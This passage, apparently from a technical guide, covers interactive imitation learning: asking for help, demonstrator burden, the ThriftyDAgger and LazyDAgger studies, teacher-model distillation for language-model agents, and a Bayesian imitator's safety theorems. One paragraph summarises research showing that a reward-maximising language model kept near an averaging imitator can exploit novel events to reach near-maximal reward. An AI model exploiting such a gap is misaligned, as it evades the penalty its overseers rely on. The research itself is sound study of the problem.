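| Before retraining | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| After retraining | 34 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Before retraining, the robot failed to ask for help in three of the nine trials in which it needed it. After retraining, it succeeded more often but didn't ask in any of the six trials in which it needed help. This is compatible with the 85% target, which allows a 15% error rate and doesn't require the robot to ask before making an error.

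A builder can measure both kinds of error as follows.

1. Freeze the imitator and the threshold, and choose starting conditions that played no part in training or calibration.
2. Run the imitator alone and log when it would have asked, without giving help. This gives its *success alone*. The *missed requests* are the share of failed runs in which it never asked, or asked too late for a rescue. The *needless requests* are the share of successful runs in which it asked.
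3. Run it again with the demonstrator available, and record the *success with help*, the number of requests and the time the demonstrator spends in control. This needs separate runs because help changes what happens next, and the demonstrator may also fail.
4. Repeat the test after each round of training and plot the *query rate over time*. A falling rate is good news only if missed requests are not rising.

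If failures would do real damage, step 2 must take place in a simulator or with a person ready to stop the robot. Each stop by that person counts as a failure.

### What a small number of trials can show

ThriftyDAgger and its demonstrator succeeded in all 20 test episodes of the ring task. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be (1 − f)²⁰. This falls to 5% at f = 13.9%, so at 95% confidence a failure rate of up to about 14% remains possible. The cable task had 15 successes in 15 attempts, which gives a limit of about 18%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure.

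When some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives an exact confidence limit on the success rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) explains that the runs must be independent, each with its own randomly drawn starting state and disturbances. Twenty attempts in one afternoon with the same operator and the same cup may therefore provide less evidence than twenty independent runs. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) argues that these limits are looser than necessary, and Gao and colleagues describe a tighter version in which 38 successes in 50 trials support a success rate of at least about 64%.

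Comparing two imitators takes more trials still. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, but there is an 11% probability that the second is better. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. The gap between 34 and 21 successes in 40 cup trials is too large to attribute to chance, if the trials were independent. The same two methods scored 27 and 21 in the simulated nut task, a difference that could well be due to chance.

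Missed requests are the hardest to measure, because only failed runs count. To show at 95% confidence that an imitator misses fewer than 5% of its failures, a builder needs 59 failures, each with a timely request. That takes about 590 runs if the imitator fails in 10% of them, and about 5,900 if it fails in 1%.

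## Handing over control and counting the cost to the demonstrator

A test records how often an imitator asks for help and how long the demonstrator then stays in control. An imitator can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a builder comparing two imitators has to know how much an interruption burdens the demonstrator.

### The burden formula

In their work on ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the demonstrator as

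B = C × (L + I).

Here C is the number of times per episode that control passes to the demonstrator, L is the delay from switching to the demonstrator and back, and I is the number of actions the demonstrator takes per intervention. The unit of time is one action. L includes the time the demonstrator takes to stop other work, get to the controls and understand what the robot is doing.

Suppose one imitator asks for help ten times per episode and needs 2 actions each time, while another asks twice and needs 25 actions each time.

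| Delay L | Ten short interventions: 10 × (L + 2) | Two long interventions: 2 × (L + 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 3.75 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 70 |

The ranking flips where L equals the number of extra actions divided by the number of handovers saved, which here is 30 / 8 = 3.75.

Because L is counted in actions, the same delay in seconds can favour either imitator. SafeDAgger's simulated car makes 30 decisions a second. If a person needs two seconds to switch to controlling the car and back, L is 60, and long interventions burden the person far less than short ones. In ThriftyDAgger's user study, described below, people took about two seconds over each action at a keyboard. The same delay gives L = 1 there, and short interventions are less of a burden.

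On the ring task from the ThriftyDAgger section, SafeDAgger's demonstrator took control 334 times for a total of 1,540 actions, and ThriftyDAgger's took control 84 times for a total of 4,153. ThriftyDAgger's demonstrator thus took control 250 fewer times but performed 2,613 more actions. ThriftyDAgger would burden its demonstrator less only if switching there and back took longer than about 10.5 actions, or 21 seconds at two seconds per action. LazyDAgger burdened its demonstrator less than either at any switching delay, but its imitator was less successful alone than ThriftyDAgger's.

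B measures the burden of helping the imitator, not what the help achieves, so an imitator that never asked for help would have a burden of zero. B also leaves out the time the demonstrator spends watching, so it understates the burden of human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger.

### LazyDAgger: a stricter test for returning control

SafeDAgger tends to produce many short interventions because the same classifier decides when the demonstrator takes over and when the imitator gets control back. If the predicted deviation hovers around the threshold, control switches back and forth. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) kept SafeDAgger's rule for requesting help but changed the rule for ending it.

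LazyDAgger introduced the kind of rule that ThriftyDAgger later built on. Under this rule, the imitator regains control only when the true deviation, not the predicted one, falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds is called a hysteresis band, and thermostats use one to keep the heating from switching on and off every few seconds.

Suppose the threshold for taking control is 0.015 and the threshold for returning it is a quarter of that, 0.00375. Over eight steps, the deviation is 0.010, 0.016, 0.014, 0.016, 0.013, 0.017, 0.009 and 0.003. With the first threshold alone, the demonstrator acts at steps 2, 4 and 6, which makes three interventions of one action. With both, the demonstrator takes over at step 2 and keeps control through step 8, which makes one intervention of seven actions. The burdens are 3L + 3 and L + 7, so the second rule is cheaper if L is above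 2. (In practice, the two rules would also lead the robot into different situations.)

LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the demonstrator's actions during training, just before the robot carries them out, and records the original action as the label. The robot then encounters a wider range of situations, and the demonstrator shows it how to recover. But a human demonstrator has to steer a robot that doesn't quite follow commands. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, let the demonstrator steer undisturbed and add noise to the recordings afterwards, in proportion to the imitator's estimated errors. In simulated reaching tasks, with a program as demonstrator, this worked as well as the best noise level found by trial and error.

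Another reason to prefer long interventions is that Wang and Kantor's imitator plans several actions at once. It can learn only from stretches of demonstration at least as long as one plan, so Wang and Kantor discard shorter ones. If a plan had eight actions, the imitator would learn nothing from the ten short interventions in the first example.

Hoque and colleagues tested LazyDAgger on three simulated walking and running tasks, with programs as demonstrators and three training runs per method. It switched control 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger. On the first task, LazyDAgger burdened the demonstrator less however long a switch took. On the other two, it did so only if switching to the demonstrator and back took longer than about 8.6 and 15.2 actions, respectively. (The paper gives half these figures because it counts each direction separately.) SafeDAgger used much less help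 on the third task, but its imitator also learned less than the other methods' imitators.

They then had a real two-armed robot smooth a crumpled cloth, line up its corners and fold it into a triangle. A human helped through a point-and-click interface, and the imitator did not learn from that help. The table shows totals over ten trials per method.

| | Successes | Switches, both directions | Human actions | Robot actions |
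|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no help | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

Under SafeDAgger's rule, the human often lost control before finishing the precise alignment stage, and five of the eight failures occurred because the trial reached its 15-action limit. LazyDAgger's rule let the human finish. The human made almost half of the actions in those trials, so the eight successes are weak evidence of the imitator's own ability. In both failures under LazyDAgger's rule, the robot did not ask for help although its action was far from the human's, so a better rule for returning control could not help.

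### Three robots and a memory game

Hoque and colleagues measured the burden on people directly in a study where ten participants each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between requests for help, the participants played a card-matching game. A chime signaled when to stop and help a robot. Under HG-DAgger, they didn't play the game because they had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in. Each session lasted 350 time steps, and each participant tried all four methods in random order.

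| | Interventions | Human actions | Task successes | Card pairs | Idle steps per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | – | – |

ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest interventions and the fewest human actions, so its burden was the lowest for any value of L. Participants rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger as about equally demanding and frustrating, and HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as worse. They found it hard to keep track of three robots under HG-DAgger, and complained that SafeDAgger kept requesting help in nearly the same situation.

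The results suggest that interruptions did little harm to the card game, which was meant to stand in for work that suffers from them. Subtracting the time spent steering from the length of the session leaves about 260 seconds for the game under ThriftyDAgger, 194 under LazyDAgger and 165 under SafeDAgger. Participants therefore found a pair every 7.9, 9.3 and 9.3 seconds, respectively. SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often as LazyDAgger without slowing them down. Most of ThriftyDAgger's lead in card pairs came from leaving people more time to play. These figures are rough, since they come from averages over ten people, and a task that takes longer to get back into, such as writing, might suffer more.

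The study also covers only one simulated task, in sessions of 10 to 13 minutes, with people aged 18 to 37 who were told to respond at once. The simulator again waited for each key press, so a slow response never put a robot in danger.

### When several robots ask at once

In the study, robots that needed help joined a queue, and the participant served them in order of arrival. All the idle time in the table comes from this queue. Under ThriftyDAgger, each robot spent about 7% of the session waiting while the participant helped another.

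The human steered for 179 of the 350 steps, or about 17% of the session per robot. At that rate, six robots would need slightly more than all of one person's time, even if their requests never overlapped and switching took no time. Each robot asked for help only about once per 100 steps of its own control, but each request led to about 23 steps of steering. A builder who adds robots without adding people therefore has to allow each robot less help, or train the imitator until it needs less.

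Queues form well before the demonstrator runs out of time. Suppose ten robots each need help 5% of the time, independently of each other. The demonstrator is busy about half the time, but two or more robots need help at 8.6% of moments, and those that have to wait lengthen the queue further. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because if the robots run the same imitator in the same warehouse and a light fails, the situation may be unfamiliar to all of them at once. With 23 actions per intervention and two seconds per action, the tenth robot in the queue would then wait about seven minutes, plus the time the demonstrator takes to switch robots nine times.

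The demonstrator can reasonably help robots in the order their requests arrive if they can all wait safely. Otherwise, a robot about to drop something should come before one that has encountered an unfamiliar object. The demonstrator could sort the queue by ThriftyDAgger's risk score, but it estimates how likely the task is to fail, not how soon.

### When the demonstrator is late or makes mistakes

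All these methods treat a situation as safe once the demonstrator has control. This seems plausible in the experiments because in many of them the simulator waited or the demonstrator was a program. *LazyDAgger*, by Hoque and colleagues, explicitly assumes that the task can be paused during a handover.

A real car keeps moving while the driver takes over. Suppose a driver who has been reading needs five seconds to look up, take the wheel and understand the traffic. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 150 metres in that time. The version of SafeDAgger's classifier that predicts deviations one second ahead would give 30 metres of warning. On the mountain road from the SafeDAgger section, the car goes over the edge after about 0.7 seconds, so even an alert driver might be too late. A request to take over prevents the accident only if it comes early enough for the driver to respond and steer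 back to safety.

The success rates at each stage multiply. Suppose the imitator asks for help before 95% of the failures it would otherwise have, the demonstrator responds in time to 90% of those requests, and 90% of those responses prevent the failure. Then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 77% of the failures are prevented. Improving the signal so that the imitator asks before every failure would raise this only to 81%.

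People also make mistakes after taking over, sometimes because control switches suddenly, as with the four-legged robot that hit walls in Kobayashi's experiment. Wang and Kantor note that constant switching can make a system oscillate, which makes it hard to give good corrections. The published totals for ThriftyDAgger's failed training episodes on the ring task don't separate failures caused by human mistakes from those where the robot requested help too late or not at all.

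If nobody responds, the imitator needs something safe to do. A robot arm can often stop where it is, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger. The builder has to choose this fallback, set a time limit after which it starts, and test it. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering ThriftyDAgger's budget at night, but the imitator would then have to handle alone some situations in which it would have asked for help during the day.

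The demonstrator may find it harder to stay attentive as the imitator improves. Requests become rarer, so the demonstrator gets less practice, and the remaining cases are probably the difficult ones. A builder can measure part of this in a simulator that keeps running during the handover, by delaying the demonstrator's response by one, two and five seconds and counting how many rescues still succeed. This shows how much warning the request signal has to give, but measuring how people respond after a long period without requests requires tests with people.

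### When the demonstrator is a larger model

If the demonstrator is another AI model, a query uses computation but doesn't interrupt a person. Researchers usually train *language-model agents* this way. These agents are language models that work through a task in turns, and at each turn they call a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, and read the result. The demonstrator, which this literature calls the teacher, is a large model, and the imitator is a smaller, cheaper one.

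Handing over control still has a fixed cost, because the larger model has to process the whole run so far before its first turn. It can reuse that work on later turns, and commercial providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for the reused part.

Suppose the run so far is 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and each turn adds 500 tokens written by the model and 500 returned by the tool. Let 1,000 tokens cost 1 unit to read, 0.1 to reuse and 5 to write. The first turn costs 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 units, and the next two cost 4.5 and 4.6. Three turns in a row therefore cost 21.6 units, while one turn in each of three such runs would cost 37.5. Like L in the burden formula, the cost of the first reading makes fewer, longer interventions cheaper.

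*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses plain DAgger to train agents that fix problems in real software projects. At each turn, the method randomly picks either the model being trained or a larger model to act, without considering uncertainty. The chance of picking the larger model is 100% in the first of five rounds, 80% in the second and 60% after that. The larger model labels every turn, whichever model acts, so the method saves no queries. The paper reports no saving in the larger model's computation and lists the cost of running it as a limitation.

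The labels did improve the imitators. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests, an imitator with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the problems after DAgger and 22.9% after behaviour cloning. An imitator with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8% and 23.4%. Behaviour cloning used far fewer runs. But when Li and colleagues matched the number of training samples for the smaller imitator, DAgger still solved more at the largest number of samples, 26% against 19% on a subset of 100 problems.

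In a version with a single handover, the imitator acted for a random number of turns and the larger model finished the run. This solved 24.5% and 27.3%, somewhat less than switching turn by turn. Frequent switching is hard on a human demonstrator, but it doesn't seem to have reduced the quality of the larger model's labels.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) looks at how to spend less on the larger model. An imitator first learns by behaviour cloning and then attempts the training tasks. The larger model takes over at a randomly chosen turn of each attempt and continues for a few turns or to the end. The researchers then add its turns to the training data. The paper mainly compares this method with spending more on complete demonstrations. Costs include output that the researchers later discarded.

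| Task | Turns per takeover | Accuracy compared with the best cloned imitator | Saving in the larger model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | 2 | +0.50 points | 20.4% |
| Command-line programming | 3 | +5.43 points | 82.7% |
| Household tasks in a text simulator | Until the end | +1.12 points | 4.9% |

The gain on household tasks is small enough to be due to chance. The takeover lengths in the table are the shortest that did well enough in the tests, so the figures are somewhat favourable. The 82.7% saving comes from a task where extra demonstrations helped little, since the best cloned imitator was only about 2.2 points better than the one trained on the initial 1,520 demonstrations.

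Handing control to the larger model for one turn was usually not enough. On the programming task, three turns instead of one raised accuracy by 7.76 points and total cost by only 11%, partly because the larger model had already read the history. Letting it continue to the end was often wasteful, since the later turns deal with situations it created itself. On the search task, two turns did about as well as a full continuation and cost 14.3% less.

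Random takeovers use the larger model on some attempts that were going well, so *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also tests a version that calls the larger model only for attempts that ended in failure. Compared with continuing every attempt to the end, this cut the larger model's cost by 30.4% on the search task and 41.5% on the household tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.48 points on the search task and 1.40 points on the household tasks, though the household drop could be due to chance.

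This trigger is a known failure rather than uncertainty. It requires checking the outcome automatically and returning to an earlier point in a failed attempt. Both are possible for a practice question, but not for an agent that has deleted a customer's files.

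## How a Bayesian imitator decides to ask

The methods described so far train over many separate attempts. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that learns in one continuous run, with no resets and no set end to training. It starts without any demonstrations and asks the demonstrator at almost every step, then less often as it learns. It keeps a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves and asks when the plausible ones disagree, without using a separate measure of novelty or risk.

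### The algorithm

Each hypothesis is a *demonstrator model*, a policy that gives probabilities for the demonstrator's next action. A model may use the whole history, so the list of models can include demonstrators who change their habits. The list can be infinite as long as it is *countable*, meaning that its models can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each model has a *prior weight*, its probability of being the true one before any evidence, and these weights add up to 1.

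At every step, the imitator does the following.

1. **Update the weights.** It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability that the model gave to every action the *demonstrator* has chosen so far. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the *posterior weights*.
2. **Form the top set.** It sorts the models from heaviest to lightest. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the summed weight of itself and all heavier models.
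3. **Take the minimum.** It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. **Act or ask.** These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The imitator picks an action with the probabilities from step 3, and with the leftover probability it asks. The demonstrator then chooses the action, which takes effect and counts as evidence in later updates.

Step 1 leaves out the imitator's own actions because they provide no evidence about the demonstrator. An imitator that counted them would become more confident just by repeating itself.

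The minimum in step 3 makes the imitator cautious. If the true model is in the top set, the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to an action can't exceed the demonstrator's probability of taking it. So the imitator is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the demonstrator would be. The guarantees in the next section depend on this.

### A car at a fork

Suppose a car reaches a fork in the road and the imitator has three models of its demonstrator.

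| Model | Weight | Probability of left | Probability of right | Weight ÷ summed weight of itself and heavier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

A model is in the top set if the number in the last column is at least α. With α = 0.1, model C is excluded, so the lowest probability of left is 0.7, from B, and the lowest probability of right is 0.1, from A. With α = 0.04, C is included, and the lowest probability of left falls to 0.2.

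| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Go right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ask | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose α is 0.04, the imitator asks, and the demonstrator goes left. The weights become 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. Model C drops out of the top set, and at the next such fork the imitator asks with probability only 0.2. If the demonstrator goes right instead, the weights become 0.29, 0.51 and 0.20. C would then be in the top set even with α = 0.1. A model that has dropped out can therefore come back, so the imitator has to keep updating its weight.

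This rule also separates randomness in the demonstrator's choices from disagreement among the top models, which ensemble variance tends to mix together. In the parked-van example, if every top model gives each side a probability of 0.5, the minimums add up to 1, so the imitator picks a side at random without asking. If one top model predicts "always left" and another "always right", both minimums are 0 and the imitator is certain to ask. But a robot that has seen three drawers opened equally often will also pick one at random, even if the user wants a particular drawer.

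### Choosing α

A model whose weight is at least α is always in the top set, because the summed weight can't exceed 1. The set never contains more than 1/α models. If a thousand models have equal weight and α = 0.01, the set includes only 100 of them, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break, so it would probably leave out the true model. With α = 0.001, the set includes all thousand.

So α has to be smaller than the true model's prior weight, with a margin because an unlucky run of evidence can temporarily reduce the model's weight. Cohen and colleagues recommend a margin of a few orders of magnitude. The builder has to estimate the prior weight without knowing which model is true, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on how to do this. A smaller α allows for more error in the estimate, but the imitator keeps asking for longer.

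### Why averaging is less cautious

The usual Bayesian way to predict with several models is to average them by weight. At the fork, the average probability of left is

0.60 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.795,

and the average probability of right is 0.205. Averages always add up to 1, so no probability is left over for asking. If A is the true model, an averaging imitator goes right about twice as often as the demonstrator would.

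Averaging does the most damage with actions that the demonstrator would never take. Suppose the lights at a level crossing fail for the first time. One model has predicted the demonstrator well for years and predicts that she will stop. A second model is identical, except that it predicts she will drive on when the lights are out. If the models are programs, each extra bit halves the prior weight, and the exception takes 10 bits, then the second model starts with 1/1,024 of the first one's weight. The two have made the same predictions until now, so her ordinary driving has not changed that ratio. An imitator that averages the two models therefore drives onto the crossing with a probability of about 0.001.

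Under the minimum rule, the imitator asks if α is small enough for both models to be in the top set, because each action then has a minimum probability of 0. If α is larger, only the first model remains and the imitator stops. When the imitator asks and the demonstrator stops, the second model's weight falls to zero.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an average of models gives a reasonable probability to whatever the demonstrator does, but also some probability to things she never does, because it can't rule them out in a new situation. This matters more when another system exploits the average. Developers often train a language model to maximise a reward while a penalty keeps it close to an imitator. They prove that if the imitator is a Bayesian average, a simple event that has never happened before lets the reward-seeking system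 aim for nearly the maximum reward at only a small penalty. They propose using the imitator that asks for help instead.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator chooses restaurants for three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions each time: should the restaurant have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram? Each client wants a "yes" to each question with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A demonstrator model is a list of these 12 probabilities, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models.

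The demonstrator gets these probabilities right by intuition. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right set. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one restaurant without one.

At the start, all the models have equal weight and are in the top set. For every question, some of them predict "always yes", so the minimum probability of any recommendation that contains a "no" is 0. The minimum for four "yes" answers is (1/3)⁴ = 1/81. The imitator therefore asks with a probability of 80/81 and otherwise recommends a restaurant with all four features. An averaging imitator would answer "yes" to each question with a probability of 2/3. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the second client always wants two of the features, so an averaging imitator would lose this client at the first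 recommendation with a probability of 1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56%.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator needed 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs, and no client quit. It queried at 1.5% of the steps, but a client needs a restaurant at only about three steps in eight, and at the others every model predicts that the demonstrator will do nothing. The queries make up about 4% of the recommendations.

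The paper also shows the imitator's reasoning at step 1,000. One possible recommendation for the second client is a restaurant with a Michelin star and the right look for Instagram, but without many vegetarian options or unfamiliar specialities. The true model gives this recommendation a probability of 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.222. Another top model is wrong about local specialities and gives it 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.111, so the probability that the imitator recommends the restaurant without asking the demonstrator is 0.111.

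The published weights imply that the demonstrator had by then chosen for this client 44 times, and that the wrong model was about four million times less likely than the true one. The imitator was cautious enough to still count the wrong model because α was so small. Applying the minimum rule to all 16 possible recommendations gives a total of 10/27, so the imitator would still ask about this client with a probability of 0.63. Since the demonstrator may choose the same kind of restaurant when asked, the client gets it with a probability of 0.111 + 0.63 × 0.222 ≈ 0.25, slightly more often than from the demonstrator alone.

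A rough calculation explains the number of queries. Suppose a client wants a feature two-thirds of the time. Each "yes" from the demonstrator halves the weight of the 1/3 hypothesis relative to the 2/3 one, and each "no" doubles it. On average, three choices produce one more "yes" than "no". The wrong hypothesis falls below 10⁻¹⁴ after 47 more "yes" answers than "no" answers, which takes about 140 choices per client, or 420 for all three. With α = 10⁻⁸, still below the true model's prior weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, the total would be only about 240, but the true model would be more likely to drop out of the top set at some point.

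The simulation shows that the algorithm works as intended, but in very favourable conditions. The true demonstrator is guaranteed to be on the list, the clients' tastes never change, and the demonstrator is always available and right. Twenty runs, like ThriftyDAgger's 20 test episodes, are also too few to establish a low failure rate.

### The pessimistic learner behind the idea

The minimum rule comes from an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes a reinforcement learner, a system that learns which actions bring the most reward. The learner holds models of the world as well as of the demonstrator. It selects world models from the highest weight down until they cover more than a share β of the total weight. It then follows the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

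Suppose two world models remain, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. An untried shortcut would earn 0.9 under the first and 0 under the second, while the usual road earns 0.6 under both. The shortcut has the higher average, 0.72, but its worst case is 0, so the pessimistic learner takes the usual road.

The pessimistic learner is so cautious that it would hardly ever explore on its own, so it sometimes lets the demonstrator act. To decide when, it samples one world model and one demonstrator model according to their weights and calculates the reward the demonstrator would get. It defers if this exceeds the worst-case reward of its own best plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero. It therefore asks mainly when the demonstrator might get more reward, whereas the Bayesian imitator asks when it is unsure which action the demonstrator would take.

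A pessimistic reward learner and an imitator can behave quite differently. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a demonstrator who flips a fair coin at every step, earning a reward of 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Their learner comes to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. This earns more reward, but an observer could eventually tell the learner from the demonstrator. An imitator that has learned the demonstrator's habits would choose heads half the time.

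The rule for forming the top set also changed. Suppose one model has 60% of the weight and a million others share the rest equally. With β = 0.99, the older rule keeps the heavy model and about 975,000 of the light ones to reach its target of 99% of the weight. The newer rule with α = 0.01 keeps only the heavy model.

### What it would cost to compute

The travel agency example is easy to compute because the 12 features are independent, so the weights of half a million models reduce to 36 numbers, one for each possible value of each feature.

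For the general case, Cohen and colleagues suggest listing all programs that compute a policy in time proportional to the length of the history, and halving the prior weight for each extra bit of length. The time limit makes the imitator computable in principle. But if the shortest program that describes the demonstrator is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, it is one of about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length, and α would have to be smaller than 10⁻³⁰¹. A program that imitates a human would surely be much longer.

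The 2020 paper contains an algorithm for searching such a list. It scores each model on the whole history, in descending order of prior weight, and stops when no unchecked model could change the result. Random behaviour by the demonstrator makes this search much longer. If she has chosen 100 times between two equally likely actions, even the true model's score has fallen by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A model with a prior weight 10³⁰ times smaller could have predicted every choice correctly, so the search has to include models with weights that small. Cohen and Hutter say that their learner is tractable only with very simple models. In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues also call the Bayesian imitator intractable without approximation and give this as the reason for not testing it.

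Approximations exist for related problems. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, because exact posterior weights are likely to be intractable for all but the simplest models. But an approximation can predict well on average and still drop the low-weight models on which the minimum depends.

Even with a perfect list of the top models, running them all would take a lot of computation. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post that announced the imitator, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared training a neural network to searching for the single most probable model. He expected efficient systems to run one model most of the time, so running many at each step could multiply the computation needed for every decision. Another participant replied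 that efficient algorithms can probably consider several plausible models, if not all of them.

A builder could apply the minimum rule to an ensemble of five networks and have the imitator ask the demonstrator with the remaining probability. But training selects networks that fit the data well, so the ensemble would almost certainly not include a model like the one that halved the imitator's probability at step 1,000, which was four million times less likely than the true model.

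## What the Bayesian imitator guarantees, and how strong the bounds are

The Bayesian imitator would usually take far too much computation to run, but its definition is exact enough for proofs. Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems about it.

### The five theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator, |A| the number of possible actions, and θ the probability that the imitator asks at a given step. Four of the theorems contain the same number:

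s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

1. *Asking fades.* The expected sum of θ³ over all steps, without end, is at most s.
2. *The truth stays in the top set.* The true model is in the top set at every step with a probability of at least 1 − α/w.
3. *The imitator converges to the demonstrator.* At each step, take the gap between the demonstrator's probability of each action and the imitator's probability of taking it unaided, and add up the gaps. If the true model never leaves the top set, the expected sum of the cubes of these totals is at most s / (1 − α/w).
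4. *Whole runs stay similar.* Under the same condition, the divergence between the imitator's runs and the demonstrator's over t steps is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w).
5. *Unlikely events stay unlikely.* Suppose an event within the first t steps has probability p if the demonstrator acts throughout, and let x = t²s / (27p). The probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true model always in the top set, is at most t²s / [log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3))]³.

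If the sum of cubes is finite, asking becomes rare but may never stop. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first 100 million.

The divergence in the fourth theorem is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strong the evidence from a run is that it came from the imitator and not the demonstrator. It is the average, over the imitator's runs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each run is under the imitator than under the demonstrator. The divergence is infinite if the imitator could do something that the demonstrator never would, so a finite bound rules this out. The bound per step shrinks towards zero as t grows, but the total bound keeps growing. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael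 Cohen confirmed that no amount of data would bring his bound on the divergence to zero.

### Why the true model rarely leaves the top set

The proof of the second theorem tracks the inverse of the true model's weight. At the fork from the previous section, model A had a weight of 0.60, so the inverse is 1.67. If A is the true model and the imitator asks the demonstrator, she goes left with probability 0.9, and the inverse falls to 1.47. She goes right with probability 0.1, and the inverse rises to 3.42. The average is 0.9 × 1.47 + 0.1 × 3.42 = 1.67, the same as before the imitator asked.

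The inverse weight therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100, however long the game lasts. The inverse weight starts at 1/w, and the true model can leave the top set only if the inverse weight reaches 1/α, which is w/α times its starting value. The probability that the true model ever leaves the top set is therefore at most α/w.

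### Why the asking fades

Suppose first that the demonstrator chooses every action, so the imitator sees them all. If the weighted average of the n heaviest models' predictions keeps giving the demonstrator's actions too little probability, those models lose weight relative to the true one. They can lose only a limited amount, because the n heaviest models together always weigh at least as much as the true model alone. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the expected sum of the average's squared errors over all time is at most 6/w + 3.

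Individual models in the top set must then be nearly right too. Each has at least a share α of the weight of some such group, so an error in its prediction shifts the group's average by at least α times the error. The bound on a single model's squared errors is therefore looser by a factor of about 1/α². Covering every model in the top set, which has at most 1/α of them, brings the factor to 1/α³.

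The imitator asks the demonstrator when its top models disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. If the demonstrator always acted, the expected sum of θ², where θ is the probability of asking, would be finite. But the imitator sees her choice only when it asks, so each disagreement counts towards the limit only with probability θ. The theorem therefore bounds the expected sum of θ³ instead.

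The third theorem follows from the same argument with little extra work. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator's unaided probabilities fall short of the demonstrator's by a total of exactly θ, the probability of asking, so the shortfall tends to zero if θ does.

### From single actions to whole runs

Let d be the probability that the demonstrator takes some action. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator takes this action unaided with probability at most d, and with probability θ it asks the demonstrator, who takes the action with probability d. The total probability of the action is therefore at most (1 + θ) × d.

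At the fork with α = 0.04, the imitator goes right unaided with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7. If A is the true model, the car goes right with probability 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17, compared with 0.1 for the demonstrator alone. The increase is largest when the models agree about a rare action but disagree about the common ones.

Over a run, these factors multiply. The first theorem implies that the expected number of queries in t steps is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3), which is the source of the t^(2/3) in the fourth theorem. The fifth theorem is weaker because the limit on queries holds only on average over runs. A rare event might occur only in the few runs where the imitator asks much more than usual. Cohen and colleagues can't exclude this, so their bound shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of 1/p.

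### How large the bounds are

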